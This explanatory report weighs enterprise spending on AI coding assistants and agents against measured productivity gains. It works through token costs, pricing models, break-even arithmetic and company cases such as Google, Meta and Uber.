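# Enterprise spending on AI coding tools, and whether small productivity gains justify it

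## What companies buy and what they pay for

AI coding assistants use large language models to help people write, change, test or explain software. Companies now spend billions of dollars a year on them, but the gains that researchers have measured are mostly modest. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier surveys and trials and found that the speedups often fall between 12 and 25 percent. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) contrasts the more favourable studies with a trial by the research group METR, in which experienced programmers working on code they knew well took longer with AI than without it.

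Informed people disagree sharply about whether AI coding tools are worth what companies spend on them. Gartner predicts that the cost of AI coding will pass the average developer's salary by 2028. *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Coding Agents Drive Up Token Costs* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays that forecast and describes firms rationing their use of the tools. In *Our AI agent experience*, Cohen (2026) argues that rationing is a mistake, because a firm can recover from overspending in the next quarter but not from being left behind. Most buyers cannot judge who is right. *Where AI costs are made or saved in software development* (McDaniel, 2026) cites IBM research in which 79 percent of executives saw productivity gains from AI but only 29 percent could measure the return with confidence. Some of the disagreement is over facts, but much of it comes from people using "spending" and "productivity"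 to mean different things.

### One bug, three tools

McDaniel notes that two years ago, AI in software development meant autocomplete and a chat window. Firms now also buy agents. To show how differently the three work, this section follows the repair of one real bug through each. The bug is in Ansible, an open-source program for configuring computers automatically.

With autocomplete, the developer does nearly all the work. She reads the bug report, finds the faulty function, works out what is wrong and starts typing the fix. The tool uses the text around her cursor to suggest the rest of the line, which she accepts or ignores. Each suggestion takes a short input and produces a handful of tokens. A token is a unit of text, a few characters long, that vendors use to measure and bill AI use.

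With chat, she still has to find the function, but she can paste it in with the error message and ask what is wrong. The model returns an explanation and corrected code. She copies the code into the project and runs the tests. If one fails, she pastes in the new error and asks again. A few rounds of this might use several thousand tokens.

A coding agent needs only the bug report. It searches the project, edits files and runs the tests by itself, calling the model after every step to choose the next one. *FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fixed the Ansible bug. It identified the right file at its second call to the model, then looked through related tests until it made its first edit at call 29. It used another 21 calls to test and recheck the patch. The repair succeeded after 50 calls and 2.7 million tokens.

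Very little of that was new code. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent resends the whole conversation each time: its instructions, every file it has opened, every test result. If the conversation starts at *c* tokens and each call adds *d*, then *n* calls process

*nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens of input. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 1,400 at each call. Fifty calls then process about 2.7 million tokens, and 25 calls only 0.9 million. Doubling the length of the session triples the consumption.

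Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, tested eight models on 500 real bugs, with four attempts at each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn conversation about code. The researchers attribute the gap to exponential growth of the input, though by the arithmetic above the growth is quadratic. MIT Technology Review, in Newsroom America's summary, puts an agent's task at only 10 to 50 times a basic chat prompt. The ratio depends heavily on how long the agent runs and on whether the count includes text the model has already processed, so no single multiple will fit every firm.

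The gap is much narrower in cost than in tokens, because vendors charge far less for text that the model has recently processed and cached. Sepidband and colleagues found that cached text made up 98 percent of the tokens in their runs with one of Anthropic's smaller models, on the set of problems that includes the Ansible bug. The table applies that share to the repair, with an assumed split for the remaining 2 percent and the Claude Opus 5.5 rates from Anthropic's *Pricing*.

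| Type of token | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input re-read from the cache | 2,646,000 | $0.20 | $0.53 |
| New input, written to the cache | 40,000 | $5.00 | $0.20 |
| Output | 14,000 | $20.00 | $0.28 |
| Total | 2,700,000 | | $1.01 |

So the repair costs about a dollar, compared with about eleven without the cache. At the same prices, a chat exchange with 3,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output costs about three cents. The agent uses nearly 700 times as many tokens as the chat but costs roughly 30 times as much. These are rough estimates, since a different model would take different steps to fix the same bug.

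An agent's token use depends heavily on how it approaches a task. Sepidband and colleagues gave the agent a tool that made it plan the Ansible repair on a diagram of the function before editing the code, and it finished in 17 calls and 0.53 million tokens, a fifth of the original consumption. Bai and colleagues found that on the same bug, with the same model, the most expensive of four attempts used on average about twice the tokens of the cheapest, and that the gap could reach thirtyfold. The expensive attempts were no more likely to succeed than the mid-priced ones, and in them the agent often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

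### From seats to tokens

Companies first bought these tools the way they buy most office software, through seat licences, which charge a fixed monthly price per user regardless of use. GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, sells its Copilot assistant to firms at $19 or $39 per user per month. A flat price works as long as each user's consumption is fairly predictable and bounded, as it is with autocomplete and chat but not with agents. When Bai and colleagues asked models to forecast their own consumption before starting a task, the forecasts were systematically too low and only weakly correlated with actual consumption (0.39 at best). Developers' estimates of how long a person would take to fix a bug were also a weak guide to the models' consumption.

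GitHub used to meter Copilot's heavier uses in "premium requests". GitHub (2026) conceded that a quick chat question and a coding session of several hours could cost the customer the same under that system, and that it had absorbed much of the rising cost of running the models. On 1 June 2026 it switched to usage-based pricing, in which the price rises with the number of tokens. Seat prices did not change, but a $19 seat now comes with $19 of credits. A firm's developers share their credits and use them up at each model's published rates. At a dollar a repair, $19 covers about one Ansible bug per developer per working day. After that, the firm pays for more credits or its developers stop using the features that need them. Autocomplete still uses no credits.

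Anthropic used to charge its large business customers a flat fee of up to $200 per user per month, which included an allowance of tokens. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Hiked the Price for Power Users* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the company began replacing this with a $20 seat plus a charge for use. An adviser who negotiates software contracts thought that costs could triple for some customers. Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* says that the seat fee now covers only access, and customers pay separately for all the tokens they use. Customers on the older flat plans move to these terms when they renew.

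OpenAI uses both systems. Its current rate card for business customers who pay in credits lists a flat charge per message for most chat models and a charge per token for Codex, its coding agent. A typical Codex task on the GPT-6.2 Sol model takes 2 to 15 credits, and the token counts in the table above would come to about 12. In *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026), OpenAI introduced seats with no fixed fee, on which customers pay only for tokens. Less than three months later, it stopped offering new ones on its Business plan, whose standard seats include a Codex allowance. Flat prices remain, but the market has moved to metered pricing for heavy use of agents.

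Moving from seat licences to usage-based pricing shifts the risk of heavy use from the vendor to the firm. A firm that has paid for a seat licence can run another task at no extra cost, but under usage-based pricing it pays for each attempt, including those that fail, and has to decide which kinds of work are worth the tokens. Newer contracts therefore include spending limits for teams and individuals.

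### Three different bills

"Multi-billion-dollar spending" on AI coding can refer to three sums, and an argument about one often gets an answer about another.

A company's bill for AI coding tools covers seats and tokens. According to MIT Technology Review, Uber used up its 2026 AI budget by April, after expanding its use of Claude Code. Comparing a company's bill with the loaded cost of its developers (pay, benefits and overheads) gives the break-even gain, the smallest productivity gain at which the tool pays for itself.

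Gartner, in *Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum* (2026), estimated the total business market for AI coding tools at $9.8 billion to $11 billion, annualized as of April 2026. An annualized figure scales the latest month or quarter up to a year, so in a growing market it exceeds what firms spent over the previous twelve months.

Vendors have their own bill for developing the models and for the data centres that train and run them. The models and data centres also serve customers who don't write code, so it is hard to say how much of the bill revenue from AI coding has to cover. Vendors pay it partly with revenue from firms and partly with investors' money, so adding the three bills together would count some dollars twice.

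A productivity gain can justify one of these bills but not another. While GitHub was absorbing the cost of long agent sessions, a firm could profit from a $19 seat that cost GitHub far more than $19 to supply. The firm's return was weak evidence that the tool was worth what it cost to run. Usage-based pricing moves the buyer's bill closer to the running cost, but the price of a token has to exceed that cost before it helps pay for the data centres.

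### What counts as a productivity gain

Researchers and companies report gains in several units. The cleanest is time per task. Researchers take comparable tasks, randomly choose which ones people may do with AI, and compare the hours. This measures how fast people finish a given task, but not whether the task was worth doing.

Another approach is to count finished work, usually pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone reviews and merges into the project. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, counts the pull requests each developer opens in a week that are merged within seven days. Such counts are easy to collect and reflect real work, but a pull request can be one line or a thousand, and the review may be a formality. In Hua's sample of 2,019 pull requests from public projects, the developers who opened them merged 95 percent, and 90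 percent had no approval from anyone else. The counts will be more meaningful at companies that require review by someone other than the developer.

Companies usually estimate the hours that AI tools free up. Google bases its "engineering velocity" measure on such an estimate, while other firms ask their staff. Vukovic and colleagues surveyed 57 employees of a technology company, and 44 put their own productivity gain at 25 percent or more, which is at or above the top of the range in the earlier studies. The employees may be right, but Vukovic and colleagues also cite recent work in which experienced developers' sense of their productivity did not match the measurements.

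The widely publicised share of code written by AI measures use, not productivity. If an agent writes 90 percent of a developer's code but she spends all the time she saved checking it, she is no more productive. Vendors present the two together. Anthropic's *Claude Code for Enterprise* page, for example, puts a dashboard of pull requests and code written with the tool's help under a heading about usage patterns and "productivity gains". *AI-driven Software Development* rejects the amount of generated code as a measure of success and prefers measures such as the defect rate and the time from starting a change to delivering it. Token consumption is an even worse measure. According to *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), some organisations reportedly rank their staff by it, and some programmers have responded by giving agents pointless work to raise their numbers.

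Comparing changes in task time with changes in output also requires converting one into the other, because the percentages differ. If a task takes a fraction *s* less time, the developer completes 1/(1 − *s*) times as many tasks in the same hours. A 20 percent cut in time is therefore a 25 percent rise in output, since 1/0.8 is 1.25. If tasks take 19 percent longer, output falls 16 percent, since 1/1.19 is 0.84. The conversion applies only to the hours spent on tasks of that kind, and most developers also do other work.

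Published figures often don't specify whether a productivity gain means more output or less time per task. Gartner, for example, reports that 90 percent of engineering leaders see improvements and that the net average productivity gain is 19.3 percent. That gain would mean about 16 percent less time per task if it measures output, or about 24 percent more output if it measures time saved.

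## The case that a gain of a few percent is enough

If a developer has a loaded cost of $200,000 a year and a GitHub Copilot seat adds as little as $228, the employer gets its money back once the tool makes her just over 0.1 percent more productive. This argument for the spending doesn't depend on AI having transformed programming, or on whether the usual speedup is nearer 12 percent or 25, since either is many times the gain needed to cover the seat.

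### The break-even gain

Call the developer's loaded cost *L*, the yearly cost of her tool *C*, and the share of her working year that the tool frees *g*. An employer keeps a developer because it expects an hour of her work to be worth at least what the hour costs, so the freed time is worth at least *gL*. The tool pays for itself once *gL* reaches *C*, which makes the break-even gain

*g*₀ = *C*/*L*

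At GitHub's current list prices, a $19-a-month Copilot seat costs $228 a year. Assuming a developer's loaded cost is $200,000 a year, the seat breaks even at a productivity gain of 0.11 percent, or about 11 minutes a month in a 2,000-hour working year. A $39 seat costs $468 a year and breaks even at 0.23 percent, or about 23 minutes a month. The break-even gain rises as the loaded cost falls, but a firm whose developers cost $50,000 each would need only 0.46 percent to cover a $19 seat.

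At a firm with 1,000 developers, the loaded cost of the developers is $200 million a year, and the seats cost $228,000 or $468,000. To break even, the tool has to add about as much work as one or two extra developers would. A gain of 1 percent would be worth $2 million, nearly nine times the cost of the $19 seats.

A speedup on coding tasks is a smaller gain over a developer's whole year, because coding is only part of the job. Suppose a developer who costs $200,000 a year spends a third of her hours on coding tasks, and AI cuts the time they take by 12 percent, the bottom of the range that Vukovic and colleagues found in earlier studies. AI then frees 4 percent of her year, worth $8,000, or 35 times the annual price of a $19-a-month seat. So a tool can be worth buying even if its gain looks disappointing next to the industry's promises.

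Copilot Enterprise, the $39 plan, requires GitHub Enterprise Cloud, according to SAMexpert's *GitHub Copilot licensing guide* (2026), so a firm that does not already subscribe to that service has to add its price. The seat fee also covers only a limited pool of credits. GitHub now also offers "Copilot access", which costs nothing or $10 per user and meters use from the first request. The break-even gain of 0.11 percent therefore holds for a firm that stays within its credits, and heavy use of agents at metered prices can raise it far higher.

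### Reviewing, fixing and wasted time

The seat is only part of the cost. Colleagues have to review the code that AI produces, and some of it contains faults that someone must fix later. Call the yearly cost of this extra work *R*. Some of the freed time also goes to waste, so let *u* be the share that goes into useful work. The break-even gain becomes

*g*₀ = (*C* + *R*)/(*uL*)

*R* should include only work that the measured gain omits. If researchers time developers from the start of a task to the end, the result already includes the minutes spent checking the AI's suggestions, and adding them to *R* would count them twice. Researchers usually don't time a colleague's review or any repairs after release.

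The table applies the formula to a developer with a loaded cost of $200,000. The figures for extra work and useful time are illustrative, and a firm would have to replace them with its own.

| Extra review and repair, as a share of the year | Share of freed time put to use | Break-even gain, $19 seat | Break-even gain, $39 seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.11% | 0.23% |
| None | Half | 0.23% | 0.47% |
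| 1 percent | All | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 1 percent | Half | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 3 percent | Half | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| 3 percent | A quarter | 12.5% | 12.9% |

The seat price hardly matters once extra review takes even 1 percent of the year, or 20 hours. Doubling the price then raises the break-even gain by a fraction of a percentage point, while tripling the review time nearly triples it. The developer in the earlier example, who frees 4 percent of her year, is well above break-even in the fourth row but below it in the fifth. She would break even only if AI cut her coding time by about 19 percent in the fifth row and by more than a third in the last. Whether a gain of a few percent is enough therefore depends much less on the vendor's price than on how well the firm handles the code and the freed time.

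The figure for useful time is the harder of the two to defend. Four percent of an eight-hour day is about 19 minutes, probably split into short periods between other tasks. A developer might use that time for more work or for a longer break. Even if she works, the extra work may be worth less than her average hour, because sensible firms do their most valuable projects first. Unused licences also weaken the case, because the cost per active user doubles if only half the staff with licences use them.

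An employer can turn freed time into money by getting more done with the same people or the same work done with fewer. The argument fails only if the firm does neither, which is why supporters emphasize companies that say they have plenty of work waiting.

### Google's 10 percent

In June 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had raised the company's engineering velocity by an estimated 10 percent (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*). Fridman guessed that AI had made him about five times as productive in his own side programming, and he expected Google's number to climb soon. Pichai answered that 10 percent was "a massive number" for an organisation with tens of thousands of engineers. For every 10,000 engineers, a 10 percent gain equals the work of another 1,000, which is worth $200 million a year at $200,000 each.

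Google bases velocity, its measure of how much engineering work gets done, on its estimate of freed hours. Pichai called velocity tough to measure and said that Google tried to do so rigorously, but he did not describe the method. Two months later, Fitzpatrick (2025), a senior vice president at Google, repeated the estimate in *14 ways Googlers use AI to work smarter*. She credited AI's help with code review, testing and migrations (moving code to a new system or language) as well as with writing code, and added that engineers could now spend the time they saved on other priorities. Google's 10 percent is therefore *g* in the formula, the time freed. The company has not given a figure for *u*, the share of that time that engineers put to good use.

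Pichai did offer indirect evidence that Google had uses for the time. He told Fridman that Google planned to hire more engineers the following year because the range of things it could do was expanding too. Love's *Alphabet CEO expects to keep hiring engineers as AI advances* reports that he said at the Bloomberg Tech conference that this would continue at least into 2026. A company short of work for its engineers does not usually hire more of them. If AI lets each engineer do more while useful projects remain, an additional engineer also becomes a better investment.

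By early 2026, Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, was telling investors that coding agents wrote about half of the company's code and that this helped engineers "do more and move faster with the current footprint". Computer Weekly took this to suggest that Alphabet did not need more developers. Doing more with the same staff would still be a return on the tools. But neither remark shows how many projects Google finished because of AI, and companies hire or stop hiring for many reasons.

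Alongside velocity, Google has published a much more dramatic number, the share of its new code that AI writes. Pichai put it at more than a quarter on an October 2024 earnings call, according to *Over 25% of Google’s code is now written by AI* (McKenna, 2024). It passed 30 percent in the spring of 2025 and reached 50 percent that autumn. By April 2026 it was 75 percent, with engineers approving all of the AI-generated code, according to *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026).

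Google's definition of AI-generated code may have changed. In the Fridman interview, Pichai described the 30 percent as code that used AI-generated suggestions "or whatever it is", while Ashkenazi spoke of code written by agents. Comparing Google with other companies is also difficult. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) sets Google's figure beside a Sonar survey in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025. "Significantly assisted" could include a lot of code that Google would not count, and the respondents were estimating from memory.

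There is no good reason to expect velocity to rise in proportion to the share of code written by AI. A 10 percent gain at 30 percent AI-written code does not imply a 25 percent gain at 75 percent. Pichai himself told Fridman that code share and productivity were different things and that productivity was more important. By the autumn of 2026 he had abandoned the code share altogether. *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that when asked on the *Big Technology Podcast* to update the old 25 percent figure, he called it "meaningless" because AI now influenced every part of the code. *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) describes the same change, from counting AI's share of the code to tracking productivity and quality.

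The new measures do not include an updated velocity estimate, at least in reports of that interview. Pichai instead cited rollbacks, in which engineers undo a change already in service, which fell by a third in the four weeks after Google launched its Gemini 4 Argon model. *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, a Chinese account of the same interview by 龙, adds that code rose by 30 percent over those weeks, though its garbled wording literally refers to code "sales". Fewer rollbacks would reduce *R*, the cost of fixing AI's output, which could matter more to the break-even gain than any change in the seat price. However, four weeks is a short period, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the new model's effect from that of other changes at Google that month.

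The 10 percent estimate therefore dates from a time when AI wrote less than a third of Google's new code, and the gain could be considerably larger today. Google's supporters would add that a larger gain isn't necessary, because 10 percent already exceeds the threshold in every row of the table except the last.

### The return on the next dollar

A firm that has recovered the cost of its tools can still be spending too much on them. The developer who frees 4 percent of her year with a $228 seat saves time worth $8,000, assuming for simplicity that she uses all of it well and causes no extra review. If her employer then spends another $5,000 a year on agent use and her savings rise to 5 percent, worth $10,000, the tools are still worth more than their total cost of $5,228. But the extra $5,000 saves only another $2,000 of her time, so the employer would be $3,000 better off without it.

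The break-even calculation shows whether a firm should buy the tool at all. To decide how much to buy, the firm has to compare the added cost of each increase in spending with the added gain. Moving a developer from the $19 seat to the $39 one costs another $240 a year, which requires a further productivity gain of 0.12 percent, or about two and a half hours of work a year. That is easy to achieve. Spending thousands of dollars on tokens is harder to justify, and a firm-wide average gain cannot show whether the added spending is worthwhile.

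Average gains also hide differences between kinds of work. Kanchwala reports that agents and engineers at Google finished one complex code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. If such migrations took up 2 percent of a company's engineering hours, doing all of them at that speed would free only 1.7 percent of the total. But a dollar of tokens might return far more on a migration than on other work. A firm that knew which work produced its gains could cut much of its spending and keep most of the benefit.

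Google's own return is especially hard to apply to a customer, because Google doesn't pay list price for its models. Its cost is the computing capacity that its engineers use. Dominguez reports that Google was short of capacity after the launch of Argon and was giving up cloud revenue in the short term to supply its frontier research. When capacity is that scarce, Google cannot sell the tokens its engineers use, so a 10 percent gain may cost it much more than $39 licences would.

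### An estimate with no outside check

Nobody outside Google can test the 10 percent estimate. To estimate the hours that AI frees, the company has to compare the time engineers spent with the time they would have needed without AI, which it can only infer. Google also sells coding tools and the models behind them, so it benefits from a favourable number. The estimate may still be right, and Pichai could easily have chosen a more flattering one. But 环球网's *宣传与实操脱节，谷歌内部吐槽AI编程短板* (2026) relays a report by the technology site 404 Media that many Google engineers, going by their own experience, disputed how useful the tools were while management promoted them. Engineers' impressions are not measurements either, and they can be wrong in both directions.

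Defenders of the spending can fairly reply that it would be justified even if the estimated productivity gain were far too high. If seat prices were the only expense, a gain one-fortieth the size of Google's estimate would cover a $39 licence. Even if extra review took 1 percent of the year and half the freed time were wasted, a quarter of Google's estimate would be enough.

That wide margin for error applies only to the size of the gain, and it does not help if AI makes developers slower. Firms cannot assume that it won't, because the experienced programmers in METR's randomized trial took longer when they used AI. A low licence price limits what the firm pays the vendor, but each lost hour still costs $100 for a developer with a loaded cost of $200,000 a year. If a tool slowed that developer by just 1 percent over the year, the firm would lose $2,000 in wasted hours, even if the tool were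 free.

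## The case that the bills have outrun the gains

Sceptical buyers can accept that a small productivity gain covers a $19 seat but argue that it doesn't cover heavy users, who now cost far more. These developers run coding agents under usage-based pricing, which has no limit unless the firm sets one. When a developer's tokens cost 10% or 50% as much as employing her, a gain of a few percent doesn't cover them.

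### Break-even at metered prices

The break-even gain is still the yearly cost of the tool divided by the developer's loaded cost. A developer who costs $200,000 a year and uses $1,500 of tokens a month would have a yearly AI bill of $18,000. The break-even gain would be 9 percent, about 80 times the figure for the $19 seat. At $7,500 a month, the yearly bill would be $90,000 and the break-even gain 45 percent.

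The productivity gains usually measured would not cover bills of $1,500 or more a month per developer. At speedups of 12 to 25 percent, a developer who spends a third of her hours on coding tasks frees between 4 and 8.3 percent of her year, enough to pay for roughly $670 to $1,390 of tokens a month. To cover $1,500 a month, the tools would have to cut her coding time by 27 percent. At $7,500 a month, even eliminating her coding time would not cover the bill, since it would free only a third of her year. The employer could recover the money only if AI also sped up the rest of her job, or if she used the freed hours to write far more code than before.

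Waste also matters more with token spending than it did with seats. If half the freed time goes unused, the break-even gain for $1,500 of tokens a month rises from 9 to 18 percent, and extra review work worth 1 percent of the year raises it to 20 percent. Google's estimated 10 percent gain, which was more than enough to justify a seat, would fall well short.

With percentages this large, it also matters whether a gain is measured as time saved or as added output. If AI also speeds up the work that fills the freed hours, a 31 percent cut in time is enough to cover the $7,500 bill. For the $1,500 bill, the required time cut and the required output gain differ by less than a percentage point.

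### From leaderboards to caps

Early in 2026 several large technology companies were urging their engineers to use as many tokens as they could, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that produce the tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of tokens a year. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports both remarks. If Bosworth is right, paying twice as much for five times the work cuts the cost of each piece of work by 60 percent, but he was describing one exceptional engineer, and Munis reports no measurement behind the multiple.

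A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked the company's 250 heaviest token users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". In 30 days the people on it used more than 60 trillion tokens, and the top user averaged 281 billion. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. Munis estimates that, at $5 per million tokens, the top user could have cost over $1.4 million. That is probably far too high, because agents mostly re-read cached text, which is billed at a fraction of the list price. Ramp (2026), a company that handles card and bill payments for American businesses, found that its customers paid an average of $0.61 per million tokens for Anthropic's models in late October. At that rate the top user's tokens would cost about $170,000, which is still close to a developer's loaded cost for a year.

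The leaderboard came down two days after The Information, a technology news site, reported on it. Meta said the employee had removed it voluntarily. Amazon's leaderboard also came down. In May, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Amazon employees were running the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the rankings. According to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, an executive then asked staff not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI". Amazon said that a group of employees had created the leaderboard and that it was never an official tool. The company now tracks how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, describes developers at Microsoft and Salesforce using up tokens in the same way to meet usage targets.

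Tokens spent on pointless tasks add to the cost that productivity gains must cover, but add nothing to those gains. A firm that rewards token use can also no longer take heavy use as a sign that its developers find the tools helpful.

Uber became the best-known case. The company encouraged its engineers, about 5,000 of them according to IET, to use Claude Code and ranked them by how much they used it. By April it had spent its AI budget for the whole year. Praveen Neppalli Naga, the chief technology officer, told The Information that he was "back to the drawing board".

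An exhausted budget does not by itself show waste. Willison (2026), in *3rd June 2026*, notes that Uber would have set its budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become. Uber misjudged demand, which it could have done whether or not the agents were useful. Willison also notes, in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both released more expensive models in April and moved to charge business customers full token prices instead of offering steep discounts. He uses about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each company and pays each $100, on individual plans that large firms cannot buy. A firm whose developers worked as he does would pay ten times as much for the same tokens.

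The doubts of Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president and chief operating officer, are harder to explain away. *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026) quotes at length from his May interview on the *Rapid Response* podcast, in which he said he could not connect the company's rising use of Claude Code to more features for customers. "That link is not there yet," he said. He acknowledged that Uber might be shipping more, but said it was very hard to show that it was producing, say, 25 percent more useful features. He also said Uber would have to start weighing the cost of tokens against headcount. Macdonald could not see a gain, but he had not measured one and found it too small. Still, an executive can ignore an unclear return on a $228 seat, but not once the company's AI budget has run out in April.

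Uber responded by capping each employee's spending at $1,500 a month on each agentic coding tool, such as Claude Code or Cursor, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Later accounts often give the cap as $1,500 per employee, which is half the actual allowance for anyone who uses two tools. Willison calculates that an engineer who reaches the cap on two tools costs Uber $36,000 a year in tool spending, about 11 percent of the $330,000 median pay package for its American software engineers. For one tool, the figure is 5.5 percent.

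Uber's total exposure is modest compared with its engineering budget. If all 5,000 engineers reached the cap on one tool every month, the bill would be $90 million a year. Angelo reports that Uber spent $951 million on research and development in the first quarter of 2026, so even this extreme case would be about 2.4 percent of a year's research and development spending at that rate.

Other large companies followed within weeks. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) lists Meta and AT&T alongside Uber among the firms capping staff use. *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"* (张), a Chinese survey, adds that AT&T restricted some employees' access to GitHub Copilot and that Walmart limited the use of its internal agents. Microsoft found that some of its engineers were using $500 to $2,000 of tokens a month on Claude Code alone. Angelo cites a report that the company began cancelling most of its direct Claude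 Code licences and moving engineers to GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. Microsoft owns GitHub, so cost may not have been its only motive.

The largest reported bills are also the least reliable evidence. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) reports an AI consultant's claim that an unnamed client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The claim rests on the consultant's word, and the sum would be nearly a fifth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the first half of the year. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) cites a more believable case of one employee who used over $150,000 of tokens in a month.

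### What a user costs

Better figures come from Anthropic and Ramp, though they cover different people. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026), the draft prospectus for its sale of shares, compares users on Claude Enterprise, its plan for large organisations. Wallstreetcn's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026) reports the comparison. In the third quarter of 2026, users who did not use Claude Code cost their employers an average of less than $75 a month. The top 5 percent of those who did use it cost about 20 times as much, or up to about $1,500 a month.

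Wallstreetcn's summary says that Claude Code users in general cost 20 times as much, but the figure applies only to the heaviest 5 percent. It doesn't show what the other 95 percent cost. It also covers only Claude Enterprise, so it omits tokens that firms buy through other channels and whatever the same developers spend on Copilot, Cursor or Codex.

Ramp's index divides each company's AI spending by its number of employees and includes only companies that pay for AI. The widely quoted figure of $7,500 comes from Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, which found that the top 1 percent of these firms spent $7,449 per employee per month, the top 10 percent $611 and the median firm $11.38. By September, these figures had risen to $9,568, $813 and $15.70.

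The $7,500 figure divides spending on all AI by all employees, so it is not the price of a developer's coding agent. If developers made up half the staff and did all the spending, the figure would be $15,000 per developer. It may also overstate spending on developers, because the index counts payments for tokens whatever their purpose. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model presumably has its customers' use in the total. The heavy spenders lean towards young companies. TechInformed reports a median of $76 per employee at firms with venture capital, compared with $7 at firms owned by private-equity funds. Ramp's customers are also not a cross-section of American business, and the top 1 percent of the paying ones is fewer than 500 companies.

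The table shows the break-even gain at each level of spending. It assumes a loaded cost of $200,000 per employee throughout, which understates the gain needed in the Ramp rows because most employees cost less than a developer.

| Who | Monthly spending per person | Break-even gain if all freed time is used | Break-even gain if half is used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median firm paying for AI (Ramp) | $15.70 | 0.09% | 0.19% |
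| Claude Enterprise user without Claude Code (Anthropic) | Under $75 | Under 0.5% | Under 1% |
| Top 10 percent of firms (Ramp) | $813 | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Top 5 percent of Claude Code users on Claude Enterprise (Anthropic) | Up to about $1,500 | 9% | 18% |
| Uber engineer at the cap on two tools | $3,000 | 18% | 36% |
| Top 1 percent of firms (Ramp) | $9,568 | 57% | 115% |

The previous section's argument still holds for the typical company that pays for AI. The sceptics' case begins around the top tenth of firms and is much stronger in the last row, where a company that wasted half its freed time would have to free more hours than its staff work to break even.

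### Gartner's forecast for 2028

In June the research firm Gartner (2026) predicted that the cost of AI coding would exceed the average developer's salary by 2028. It expects token consumption to keep rising as firms hand more work to agents and light users become regular ones. It also expects vendors to keep moving customers from per-seat to usage-based pricing, and to raise the price of their models to pay for data centres and make a profit. Gartner also blames firms for letting agents run without supervision and giving them far more text than they need.

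Gartner's announcement gives neither the salary nor the projected cost, and the prediction depends heavily on both. An American software engineer earns roughly $16,000 a month, according to The Next Web. Ramp said in June that even the top 1 percent of companies in its index spent less than half an engineer's pay on AI per employee, and by September they spent about 60 percent. Their spending grew by 28 percent between those two editions, and at that pace it would pass $16,000 during 2027. The median company's spending grew faster, by 38 percent, but it started so low that it would take about seven more years to reach that amount. Growth rarely holds steady for that long, so these dates are not forecasts. Gartner's prediction is about the average developer. It looks plausible for a few hundred unusual companies but very unlikely for the average one.

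The bills are more likely to have outrun the gains where salaries are low, because the list price of a token doesn't fall with local wages. Two tools at Uber's cap cost as much as a developer who earns $36,000 a year. For a developer with a loaded cost of $50,000 a year, spending $1,500 a month requires a productivity gain of 36 percent to break even.

The weakest assumption is that models will become more expensive. Gartner expects the cost of running the most advanced models to fall by 90 percent between 2025 and 2030, as Angelo reports, but it thinks vendors will keep part of the saving and agents will use up the rest by consuming more tokens per task. Both may be true, but competition could force vendors to pass on more of the saving. Gartner also sells advice to the managers it is warning, and the announcement ends with recommendations for keeping the cost down. A firm that followed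 them would presumably stay below the figure Gartner predicts.

### Paying less per task

Supporters of the spending argue that sceptics are extrapolating from the worst months of an immature market, and that firms are buying finished tasks, which are getting cheaper. Anthropic states in its prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5 "reduced customer costs per task by approximately 40%" compared with Claude Opus 5. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, singles this out as one of the few concrete product figures in the document. If that holds for a developer who uses $1,500 of tokens a month, the same work would cost $900 and break even at a 5.4 percent productivity gain. Anthropic is the seller and was comparing two of its own models, so a firm would want to check the figure against its own tasks.

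Uber also reported progress after its difficult spring, though its caps were still recent. In August, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that the company had quadrupled the number of employees using the most advanced tools while its cost per token fell. It had improved its caching, changed the default model and let engineers see their spending by the hour. Naga attributed the progress to treating efficiency "as an engineering problem rather than a budget problem".

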